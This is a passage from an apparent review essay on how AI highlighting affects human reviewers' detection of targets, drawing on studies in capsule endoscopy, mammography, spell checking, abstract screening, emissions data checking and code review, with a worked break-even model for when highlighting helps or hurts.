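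The reviewers discussed so far could all look at the whole image. Some software for long recordings instead removes the frames it rates as irrelevant. Using such software tests an assumption behind much of the worry about highlights, that a person should review everything the AI left unmarked.

Wolfe has suggested something similar for mammography. In Gommers's data, the AI could have spared radiologists from examining half of the healthy women without missing a cancer. The study included only 75 cancers, though, so missing none is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. The remaining search would also still be hard, because cancer would still be rare. According to Hall's 2025 article, Wolfe calculates that removing half of the cases would raise the prevalence of cancer in a North American screening population only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

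Doctors already work this way in capsule endoscopy. The patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which films the small intestine. A doctor then searches tens of thousands of frames for abnormalities that may appear in only a few.

Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, compared two ways of reading the same videos from 133 patients at 14 European centres. One doctor watched the full video. A second doctor at another centre, who did not know the first doctor's findings, watched only the frames an AI had selected, with a blue box around each suspected abnormality. All the doctors had read at least 500 capsule videos before the study. A panel of experts then compared and judged both doctors' findings.

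| | Full video | AI-selected frames |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in whom the reader found a relevant lesion (of 105) | 83 | 98 |
| Relevant lesions found (of 364) | 236 (65%) | 320 (88%) |
| Lesions with high bleeding potential found (of 123) | 98 (80%) | 108 (88%) |
| Average number of frames | 28,810 | 1,199 |
| Average reading time, small intestine | 33.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

Review of the 4% of frames that the AI selected found more lesions than review of all the frames, and took about a ninth of the time. The AI left out only two of the 364 lesions, but readers missed another 42 that were in the frames they saw.

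These figures are the strongest argument against requiring full review, because they suggest that in this setting extra reading time is better spent on the frames the AI selected than on those it discarded. Watching the discarded frames too would have taken about half an hour more per patient, or over 60 hours across the trial, and recovered at most two known lesions. A second person could have reviewed all the selected frames, which contained 42 overlooked lesions, in about eight hours.

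Even a much weaker AI would have matched the full review, assuming the readers stayed just as attentive. Readers using the AI recognised 88% of the lesions it showed them. At that rate, they would have needed to see only 267 of the 364 lesions to equal the 236 that the full-video readers found, so the AI could have left out about a quarter. Their conditions were good for staying attentive, because they played the selected frames at two to five a second instead of ten and saw lesions far more often.

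The trial probably makes the AI look slightly better than it is. The totals show that the 364 lesions are those that at least one of the two readers found, so a lesion that the AI discarded and the full-video reader also missed would not be counted. Full-video readers found about 65% of the counted lesions. If they find the same share of the lesions the AI discards, the two known AI misses imply about three in all. The number would be higher if the lesions that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

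The clinical gain is also smaller than the count of lesions suggests. Of the 84 extra lesions the AI-assisted readers found, 74 had only moderate bleeding potential. This group includes red spots, which doctors now consider irrelevant. For lesions with high bleeding potential, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The manufacturers supplied the equipment, and one of them had given money or travel support to several researchers, including some on the expert panel.

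Newer trials have found similar results. Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, studied 242 patients at two British centres, about half with suspected Crohn's disease rather than bleeding. Experts found a lesion that explained the symptoms in 128 of them. Readers missed it in 19 patients with the standard method and in six with the AI, and reading time fell from 38 to 18 minutes. (The paper lists the sensitivity of standard reading as 96.5%, which is incompatible with 19 misses in 128. The sensitivity and the specificity, listed as 85.3%, were probably swapped.) All the standard readings came first, so the comparison has the same weakness as Taib's.

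*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports on an AI that adds boxes to the video. Readers found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the boxes and 86.4% without them, and the average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with nearly nine-tenths in Spada's trial. The systems and readers differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of the time savings in this field seem to come from removing frames.

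*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* (Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of four capsule systems and found that software cut reading time by 50–92%. With an early version of one rapid-viewing mode, however, sensitivity was 11 percentage points lower than with standard reading. Readers using another system, which shows them the 100 frames it ranks highest, found more active bleeding but fewer ulcers. None of the eight studies measured whether patients received treatment sooner or bled less afterwards.

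AI highlighting may also increase false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* cites pooled results in which AI raised the sensitivity of capsule reading from 86.0% to 92.4% but lowered specificity from 99.8% to 53.7%. Spada's trial can't show whether specificity fell, because its expert panel accepted every relevant lesion that either reader had reported.

For suspected bleeding in the small intestine, requiring a person to watch every frame would probably take longer and cause more lesions to be missed, provided the software is as good as the system in Spada's trial. This conclusion depends on two measured facts, that people find only about two-thirds of the lesions in a full video and that the AI discards almost none. In Taib's study, by contrast, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, so their own search was very valuable.

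### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, the doctor steers a camera through the large intestine while the AI draws boxes around suspected polyps on the live picture. The AI can't mark a polyp that stays hidden from the camera behind a fold. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* distinguishes polyps missed because the doctor didn't expose enough of the intestinal wall from those that were on the screen but went unrecognised. Boxes can help with recognition. If they also made doctors inspect the wall less thoroughly, more polyps could stay off the screen, where neither the doctor nor the AI can detect them.

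It isn't clear how much the boxes help in practice. According to *Identifying key mechanisms*, doctors in randomised trials found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in a higher share of colonoscopies with AI than without it. But *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* cites a more recent meta-analysis, which included results from routine practice and found no improvement in this measure, the adenoma detection rate. Doctors searching less carefully because an AI is running could explain this pattern, as could differences in skill, the explanation favoured in the paper.

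Gaze recordings could help decide between these explanations, but the evidence is thin. The eye-tracking in *Identifying key mechanisms* concerns polyps that doctors missed without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* covers colonoscopy with AI, but it reports observations of how specialists used the system at work in hospitals. Such observations can show how a doctor responds to a box, but not how many unmarked polyps the doctor missed. Measuring that would require comparing the same doctors' gaze and misses with the boxes on and off.

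### Baggage, surveillance and drone footage

Airport screeners, like Taib's readers, are trained to search cluttered X-ray images for something rare. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports laboratory work on how cues make people stop searching too soon, and its authors think the results matter for baggage screening as well as medicine. That inference is reasonable, but the results don't show how large the effect would be at a checkpoint. The authors advise designers to take special care over how cues appear and what happens when cues are wrong. Screeners have only seconds for each bag, which could make them rely more on highlights. They can also have a suspicious bag searched, so a false highlight does much less harm than in breast screening. A designer could therefore accept more false highlights in exchange for fewer AI misses.

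Evidence about surveillance and drone footage is even thinner. The closest experiment is the small military study by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, which used simulated terrain rather than footage. It found that arrows drew attention away from a more important target. That finding is most relevant to an analyst watching a live drone feed, who can't go back to part of the scene after the camera has moved on.

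Recorded footage is more like capsule endoscopy. An analyst with eleven hours of video and a strip of flagged frames could save most of a working day by watching only those frames. Whether that is wise depends on how well the AI has performed on similar material. Before Spada's trial began, the AI's developers had trained it on images from 1,970 patients and tested it on videos from another 5,000. A weapon detector tested on daytime street scenes has no comparable record for a dark car park. A team that wants to skip the unflagged frames should first test the detector on car-park footage in which the weapons are already known.

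Capsule readers also know in advance what they are looking for. Their AI selects frames that show any of ten listed kinds of abnormality, which cover most of what the doctor cares about. An investigator may need to notice something nobody listed beforehand, such as a person who walks past the same door four times. Even a perfectly accurate weapon detector would not flag those frames, and its sensitivity to weapons does not measure how much else of interest the unflagged frames contain.

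## What highlights do to the review of text, tables and code

Like a weapon detector, a spelling checker flags only the kinds of error its makers planned for. An older checker won't flag "rolls" in "similar rolls", even if the writer meant "roles", because "rolls" is a real word. In the early 2000s Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues tested whether people still catch such errors when a checker has marked up the page.

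CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gives early results from 33 undergraduates who proofread a one-page business letter. Half of them used Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker.

| Students' verbal test scores | Average errors without the checker | Average errors with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

The better students lost nearly all of their advantage. But each average comes from only about eight people and combines two kinds of error. Students who left "rolls" unchanged made an omission error. The checker also wrongly suggested changing "Bales has" to "Bales have", and students who accepted the change made a commission error.

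The full results, published in 2005, cover 65 students and separate the two. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. That makes only 15 places to go wrong, so the averages of 16 and 17 must come from a different count. The checker brought the weaker students up to the level of the stronger ones on the errors it flagged. Of the errors it missed, the stronger students left about twice as many uncorrected with the checker on as with it off, and did no better than the weaker students. Both groups did worse on the correct passages when the checker flagged them.

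Verbal skill therefore did not protect students from either kind of error. The checker's misses could hurt the stronger students more because, without the checker, they would have found more of those errors.

A later experiment with 64 college students found a benefit but no clear harm. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, students made fewer spelling errors when they wrote a story with a checker, but not fewer homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which". Poor spellers were more likely than good ones to say that they put less effort into spelling with the checker. In Galletta's experiment, the stronger students lost most on unflagged errors, so the two studies differ on who is most at risk.

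### Screening abstracts

Researchers writing a literature review first read hundreds or thousands of abstracts to decide which studies are relevant. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) gave this job to paid online workers. In one task, workers judged whether a study involved people over 60, and in another, whether it involved technology for online social interaction. In an easier third task, they decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

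Other workers had highlighted the passages they thought settled each question, and two researchers rated how useful the highlights were. The team then showed four groups useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents, with unhelpful highlights on the rest. A fifth group saw several people's highlights combined, and a sixth saw none. In all, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

| Task | Median accuracy, no highlights | Median accuracy, all highlights useful | Median time, no highlights | Median time, fastest group with highlights |
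|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 60 | 67% | 78% | 12.8 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | 32.5 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 15.6 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

The 11-point gain on the first task could easily be due to chance. Highlights saved time on the other two tasks but did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the three. Poor highlights could lower accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were useful only a third of the time were less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights.

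The group whose highlights were all unhelpful was the fastest on the social technology task. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights and looked at the rest of the text. Ignoring the highlights would explain why they were no slower than people without highlights, but not why they took 43% less time. They may have read less, so their speed alone doesn't show that they did the task well.

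The study also gives indirect evidence about what happens when AI misses a relevant passage. The researchers called a highlight "neutral" if it gave no information about the question, which left any passage that did settle the question unmarked. They called a highlight "bad" if it could lead a worker to the wrong answer. They scored each group with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when people find most of the relevant papers and select few irrelevant ones. On the social technology task, F1 was 0.72 without highlights, 0.68 to 0.70 with neutral highlights, and 0.18 to 0.55 with bad ones.

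People did almost as well when the highlights missed the important passage as when there were no highlights, but much worse when the highlights misled them. The abstracts with bad highlights may have been harder, which would exaggerate the difference. Misses plausibly do little harm in a text that takes half a minute to read, because people can easily read the rest, but they may not read the rest of a 400-page file.

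Workers seemed to rely on the highlights more as the text got longer. On the social technology task, those with highlights spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones. In a second experiment, which used only long abstracts, 83% of the highlights were useful. When workers saw six abstracts on a page, the highlights cut the median time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and median accuracy stayed at 67%. However, 41% of the workers offered the job with highlights took it, compared with 23% of those offered it without. The group without highlights may therefore have been more committed, which could hide a gain in accuracy from the highlights.

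A third experiment used highlights from three language models of the time. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the model and the task, and F1 was lower than without highlights in all nine combinations. Today's models choose passages far better, so those percentages are out of date, but one failure is still worth testing for. The question-answering model highlighted a passage even when the paper contained nothing relevant, which gave workers a reason to accept a paper they should have rejected.

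Other studies also found that highlights saved readers time without improving their accuracy. In a 2016 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited by Ramírez and colleagues, online workers annotated privacy policies faster when software highlighted the relevant paragraphs, with no change in accuracy. Researchers also found information faster, with similar accuracy, when they used *Scim* (Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2023), a reading tool that highlights parts of scientific papers but keeps the full text visible.

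The savings are less dependable in tasks such as translation, where people have to work through the whole text, than in screening abstracts, where they can stop at the sentence that settles the question. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Three-quarters of them saw highlights on likely errors, from one of three sources. No source made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on biomedical texts than in their own later work without highlights, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, but the highlights marked most of them, so the experiment is a poor test of how well translators catch unmarked errors.

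### Checking values an AI has taken from tables

Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in tables with many different layouts, and an AI can extract the figures for a person to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 2,784 participants did this checking. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias.

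Each participant saw ten tables. Each table had a value above it that supposedly came from an AI, and the participant had to say whether the value was correct. The first three values were either all right or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one.

Participants who had to type a correction accepted more wrong values than those who only had to click, as one would expect of people saving effort, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who clicked, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI without making them less accurate overall. This is still a problem if a wrong figure in the final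 data does more harm than a needless correction.

Neither accuracy is impressive, since rejecting all seven values would have scored 57%. How often people noticed an error depended on what they needed to know to spot it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

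Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptical participants were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more right ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the AI's first three values were right or wrong. In the space-capsule experiments, by contrast, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to follow it later when it was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that an early error can only reduce trust if people notice it, and the participants checking the AI's values accepted many wrong ones.

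Every screen drew attention to one value and contained a question about it, so the experiment tests how people handle wrong outputs, not whether they notice unhighlighted material. An AI miss in this work would be an emissions table that the AI skipped, and even a careful reviewer who checked only the extracted values would never learn that the table existed. The experiment also doesn't show how much harm the AI did, because no group worked without its suggestions.

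### Code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlights help programmers find mistakes in code written by a code-completion tool. Thirty programmers at a technology company had ten minutes to correct each of three short pieces of faulty AI-written code. One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on the words and symbols to which the AI had given the lowest probability when writing. The third had highlights on the words and symbols that most programmers in an earlier group had changed.

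Highlighting the code the AI was unsure about was no better than highlighting nothing. An AI can be unsure simply because a variable could have many good names. With highlights based on changes earlier programmers had made, people finished in 8.6 minutes on average, against 9.3 without highlights, and their code passed 50% of the tests instead of 38%, although both differences could be due to chance.

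Programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted code unchanged when the highlights showed earlier programmers' changes, compared with 79.3% of all the code when nothing was highlighted. This difference does not necessarily mean that they neglected the unhighlighted code, because the highlights were on the parts most in need of change and the rest needed fewer changes.

The published averages allow a rough but fair comparison, using the same code with and without highlights. They imply that the highlights covered about 23% of the code. Without highlights, programmers left 53.5% of that portion and 79.3% of all the code unchanged. If *x* is the percentage of the remaining code they left unchanged, then 0.23 × 53.5 + 0.77*x* = 79.3, so *x* is about 87%, the same as with highlights. The highlights led programmers to change more of the marked code and made no visible difference to how much they changed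 elsewhere.

People can check unhighlighted code less carefully even when they edit it just as much. In interviews, several programmers said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

Some errors are omissions, so there is nothing to highlight. One of the three pieces of code did not handle a special case, and fixing everything highlighted would make the code pass all the tests but leave this gap. Three of the nine programmers with the better highlights submitted the code with the gap, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show an effect. The same difficulty arises with documents, for example when a lawyer needs to notice that a contract has no clause on change of ownership.

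The most direct evidence about reviewing code comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. A third of the reviews started from scratch. Another third started from comments written by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and the rest from a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

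| | No AI comments | ChatGPT's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the starting comments (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines of code with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

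Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments kept most of them and added few of the planted problems on their own. They reported more problems in total, but independent developers rated ChatGPT's additional problems as less serious than the planted ones. The differences in review time could be due to chance. Reviewers were about equally confident in all three conditions, so their confidence didn't indicate what they had missed.

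Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments biased reviewers towards the places ChatGPT had pointed to. The 50% figures alone don't prove it. If ChatGPT found only easy problems, its 42% could all be among the 50% that people find anyway, and its comments would not have led reviewers to miss anything. If instead people were as good at finding the problems ChatGPT missed as the ones it found, a normal review would have caught half of the remaining 58%. Added to ChatGPT's 42%, that makes 71%, so the comments would have led reviewers to miss about 21% of all the problems. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many of the problems ChatGPT missed were found by each group. Taib and colleagues measured this for cancers.

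Reviewers who had ChatGPT's comments still searched for problems themselves. On average, they kept 7.1 of the problems it listed and reported 4.7 more of their own. People who started from scratch reported 7.7, but some of those would already have been on ChatGPT's list.

The line counts are better evidence of a shift in attention. Reviewers commented on about as many lines per review with AI as without, but their comments overlapped more when they had all started from the same list. A second reviewer is therefore likely to catch less of what the first one missed if both start from the same AI comments.

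Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have missed.

Comments show only what reviewers chose to report. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked where 32 software professionals looked as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages were highlighted and labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it was labelled this way. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change.

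These highlights marked who had written the code, not where the problems were, so they are a weaker cue than ChatGPT's comments. The label also included the AI's supposed instructions, which 14 reviewers used in their review, and this may account for some of the extra time. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found. Reviewers had at most ten minutes for each file, so spending longer on labelled code could have left less time for the rest.

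How much an AI leaves unmarked depends on what it knows about the project. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT matched 10% of the 447 comments that human reviewers had made on 179 proposed changes, partly because it lacked context. It also found problems that the reviewers had not raised. A current model with access to the whole project should match more.

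Tufano and colleagues recommend showing AI comments only after a person has finished reviewing, because of the bias they found. Developers may not like that order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to see the AI's review at the start instead of asking for help when they wanted it. Their preference varied with how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it doesn't show which order leads to fewer misses.

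### From students and online workers to professionals

These effects can also occur in experienced professionals, such as Taib's radiologists and Tufano's developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. But Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that studies disagree on whether experts in a field show automation bias, and that researchers too rarely test systems on the people who would use them.

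Pay and responsibility are the obvious differences. Ramírez's workers earned about five cents an abstract, so they had reason to hurry. Having to answer for a missed document gives a lawyer a reason to keep reading, though a lawyer with a fixed fee and a deadline may not have one. Beck's study doesn't show whether higher stakes would help, because its bonus of £0.75 for one person in ten was a small incentive.

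Skill may matter more. Ramírez and colleagues note that experts screen abstracts with over 96% accuracy, while the median worker in their experiment managed 67%. Good highlights can therefore improve an expert's accuracy only slightly, and experts, like Galletta's stronger students, can lose more accuracy than weaker reviewers when the highlights miss something. Highlights that leave online workers' accuracy unchanged could lower experts' accuracy, unless experts also read more of the unmarked text than online workers do.

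The material in these experiments differs from real review work at least as much as the people do. Between 40% and 54% of Ramírez's abstracts were relevant, and four of the seven values that counted in Beck's experiment were wrong. In a legal file, perhaps one page in a hundred matters, so the low-prevalence effect makes reviewers miss more. Reading the rest of the file also takes hours, whereas in the experiments it took seconds. Both differences should make AI misses more harmful in long documents than they were in these experiments.

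None of these studies gave lawyers a long file and counted the relevant passages they missed outside the highlights. The closest is the work on privacy policies, which used online workers and reported overall accuracy. A law firm can reasonably expect highlights to save time when its reviewers only need to find a decisive passage, but these experiments do not rule out that the reviewers would miss more than before. The firm could get better evidence about its own files by sampling the documents that the AI left unhighlighted.

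## Working out whether highlighting will find more or fewer targets

A law firm can learn how much its AI misses by sampling the unhighlighted documents, but the sample won't show whether its reviewers would find more targets without the AI. That depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the share of targets the AI highlights. Let *g* be the gain on those targets, measured as the percentage-point increase in the share reviewers find with highlighting compared with unaided review. Let *l* be the loss on the targets the AI misses, measured as the percentage-point decrease in the share reviewers find.

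### The break-even point

Highlighting changes the share of all targets found by *sg* − (1 − *s*)*l*. Reviewers find more in total when *sg* is greater than (1 − *s*)*l*, and the two effects cancel out when

*s* = *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose there are 100 targets and the AI highlights 90 of them. Assume also that reviewers would find 80% of those 90 without highlighting and 90% with it. For the loss on targets the AI misses, we can use the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, in which the median reader's sensitivity on such targets fell from 71% to 39%, or 32 percentage points.

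| | Targets | Found in unaided review | Found with highlights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 90 | 72.0 | 81.0 | +9.0 |
| AI misses | 10 | 7.1 | 3.9 | −3.2 |
| All | 100 | 79.1 | 84.9 | +5.8 |

Highlighting breaks even when the AI highlights 32/42, or about 76%, of the targets. If it highlighted only 70%, reviewers would find 2.6 fewer targets than they would without it.

The AI marked only 65% of the 40 cancers in Taib's test set, which deliberately included many AI errors. With the assumed ten-point gain, the median reader would have found about two fewer cancers with the AI than without it. A total from such a set doesn't indicate how many cancers readers would find in a clinic.

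The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *g* to *l*, and it moves a long way within the plausible range.

| Loss on AI misses | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 20 points | 91% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 32 points | 94% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 50 points | 96% | 91% | 83% | 71% |

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues give a second estimate of the loss. On cancers in mammograms that the software had left completely unmarked, readers had a sensitivity of 54% without the software and 33% with it, a loss of 21 points. However, different readers took part in the two conditions.

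The gain, *g*, is less certain. A gain of about ten points would fit Gommers's study, but the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, so the true gain could be much smaller. If the AI highlights 90% of targets and the loss is 32 points, highlighting will find more targets only if *g* is at least 3.6 points. The gain probably also varies with the reader. Pesapane describes a study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

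Before it shows anyone a highlight, a team can work out the most targets that highlighting could gain or lose by running the AI over old cases that people have already reviewed unaided. Reviewers can gain only targets that the AI marks and they missed unaided, and can lose only targets that they found unaided and the AI misses. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports these counts for 309 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had cancer in the first. The AI and the radiologists both detected 205. The AI alone detected 66, which is the most that highlights could have added, and the radiologists alone detected 38, which is the most that highlights could have made them miss. When Taib's readers used highlights, they missed 45% of the targets that they had found unaided and the AI had missed. At that rate, these radiologists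 would have missed 17 of their 38, and would have needed to accept 17 of the AI's 66 to find as many cancers as they did unaided.

### What the total hides

In the example, reviewers gain nine targets and lose 3.2. If each lost target matters 2.8 times as much as each gained one, the losses cancel the gains. If a lost target matters *k* times as much, the break-even point becomes *kl*/(*g* + *kl*). Raising *k* from 1 to 3 raises the break-even point from 76% to 91%.

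The targets an AI misses can differ from those it finds. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI in breast screening, includes a 2021 study by Lang in which an AI flagged 61 cancers and missed seven. All seven missed cancers were invasive, whereas 11 of the 61 flagged cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Six of the seven were star-shaped masses in dense breasts. Three of the seven were small, low-grade tumours, so the missed cancers were not all of the most dangerous kind. Seven cancers are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to help a clinic decide which women to look at more closely.

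Of the 38 second-breast cancers that only radiologists detected, 68% were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 53% of those that both the radiologists and the AI detected. An AI can also miss every target of a particular kind. If a law firm's AI can't read handwriting, *s* is zero for handwritten notes, and highlighting can only lower the number of relevant notes that reviewers find. The reviewers could still find more relevant documents overall if most of the firm's evidence is typed.

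The total also averages over reviewers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without computer marks, in random order. The original study found no significant effect on average. But with the marks, the 44 readers who were less good at telling women with cancer from healthy women detected the 45 easier cancers more often, by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers detected the 15 harder ones less often, by 14.5 points. Across all readers, that is about 32 detections gained and 13 lost. A clinic staffed mainly by readers like those six could miss more cancers with the same software.

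These results need some caution because the researchers drew the lines between easy and hard cases, and between better and worse readers, after looking at the data, which tends to exaggerate differences. Six readers picked for their high unaided scores would also probably score somewhat lower the next time, with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' overall scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity.

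The loss *l* can be small because people and the AI miss the same targets. Suppose unaided reviewers find only 5% of the targets the AI misses. Then *l* can't exceed five points, and with a ten-point gain the break-even point is at most 33%. Highlighting looks safe, but reviewers miss 95% of those targets even without highlighting. Any report of *l* should therefore include the unaided detection rate on AI misses.

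Software and reviewers usually miss some of the same targets. In Povyakalo's data, the software marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total marked as 45, not 41.) Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram has been read as clear, also give a rough idea of this overlap. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI gave 17 of 46 such cancers its highest risk score and 19 a low one. Radiologists who looked back at those 19 saw no sign of cancer in 12, so a more careful search would not have found them.

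Shared misses are harder to interpret when the person could see the AI's output. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as first reader, and the second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Perhaps nobody would have found those 32, or the second readers might have found many of them if they had worked alone.

Overlap also affects which AI a team should buy. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked through an example in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, using invented figures that they considered realistic in size.

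| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| The AI misses | 7% | 41% |
| The reader misses, when the AI marks the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| The reader misses, when the AI does not | 18% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 cancers, this reader misses 189. If the developers cut the AI's misses tenfold on easy cancers alone, the AI would miss 57 fewer, but the reader would find only about two more, because the reader finds most easy cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cancers alone would remove only 37 AI misses, but the reader would find 18 more cancers. The first improvement would still look better in marketing material, because it raises the AI's overall sensitivity more.

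### Choosing the threshold

An AI typically gives each region or passage a score and highlights those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some AI misses into correct highlights. In the worked example, highlighting one of these targets adds *g* + *l*, or 0.42, to the expected number of finds, because it avoids the neglect of unhighlighted material and also draws reviewers' attention to the target.

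Suppose 10,000 items contain 100 targets, and lowering the AI's threshold raises its sensitivity from 90% to 95% but reduces its specificity from 90% to 80%. Reviewers find 2.1 more targets but face false highlights on 990 more items. In Taib's study, according to AuntMinnie, readings with four or more highlights took nine seconds longer than those with none, or at most about 2.25 seconds per highlight. At one highlight per item, the extra false highlights would take up to 37 minutes to review, or 18 minutes for each additional target. That time is worth spending to find a cancer, even though the estimate leaves out the burden of recalling healthy women, but it may be too long to spend finding a marginally useful email.

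This assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same, but they may not. If the many false highlights lead reviewers to dismiss some correct ones, and *g* falls from 10 points to 7.8, the benefit of the lower threshold disappears. The loss may also grow. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four mixtures of missed and false marks. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas.

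This can happen even when reviewers don't trust the AI too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note that every false highlight takes time and thought to dismiss, which leaves less of both for searching elsewhere. A lower threshold also makes it reasonable to search the unhighlighted material less. For these reasons, the setting that works best for the AI alone may not be the best one for the AI and the reviewer together.

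The best setting may also differ between people. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reports an experiment in which 47 people corrected spelling in four passages of about 650 words, under a time limit. A simulated spelling checker highlighted suspect words in red, at one of two thresholds. In an easy passage, the sensitive setting marked all 13 misspellings and nine correct words. The stricter setting marked seven of the misspellings and three correct words. Each setting therefore made nine errors, but six of the stricter setting's errors were missed misspellings.

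The setting made little difference on average. Editors left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one, and about 12 in a difficult passage with either. But on easy passages the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On difficult passages the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

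The results on the easy passages may mean that good editors can dismiss false highlights but have more to lose from AI misses, as in Galletta's experiment with a real spelling checker. The results on the difficult passages don't fit this explanation well. The statistical evidence is also weak. Only one of Gadala and colleagues' eight tests of the link between ability and setting was significant, although three of four tests that also took difficulty into account were. They didn't include unaided editing, so the experiment can't supply values for *g* and *l*. It supports their advice to test settings on the actual users and tasks better than it supports any rule about which users should get which setting.

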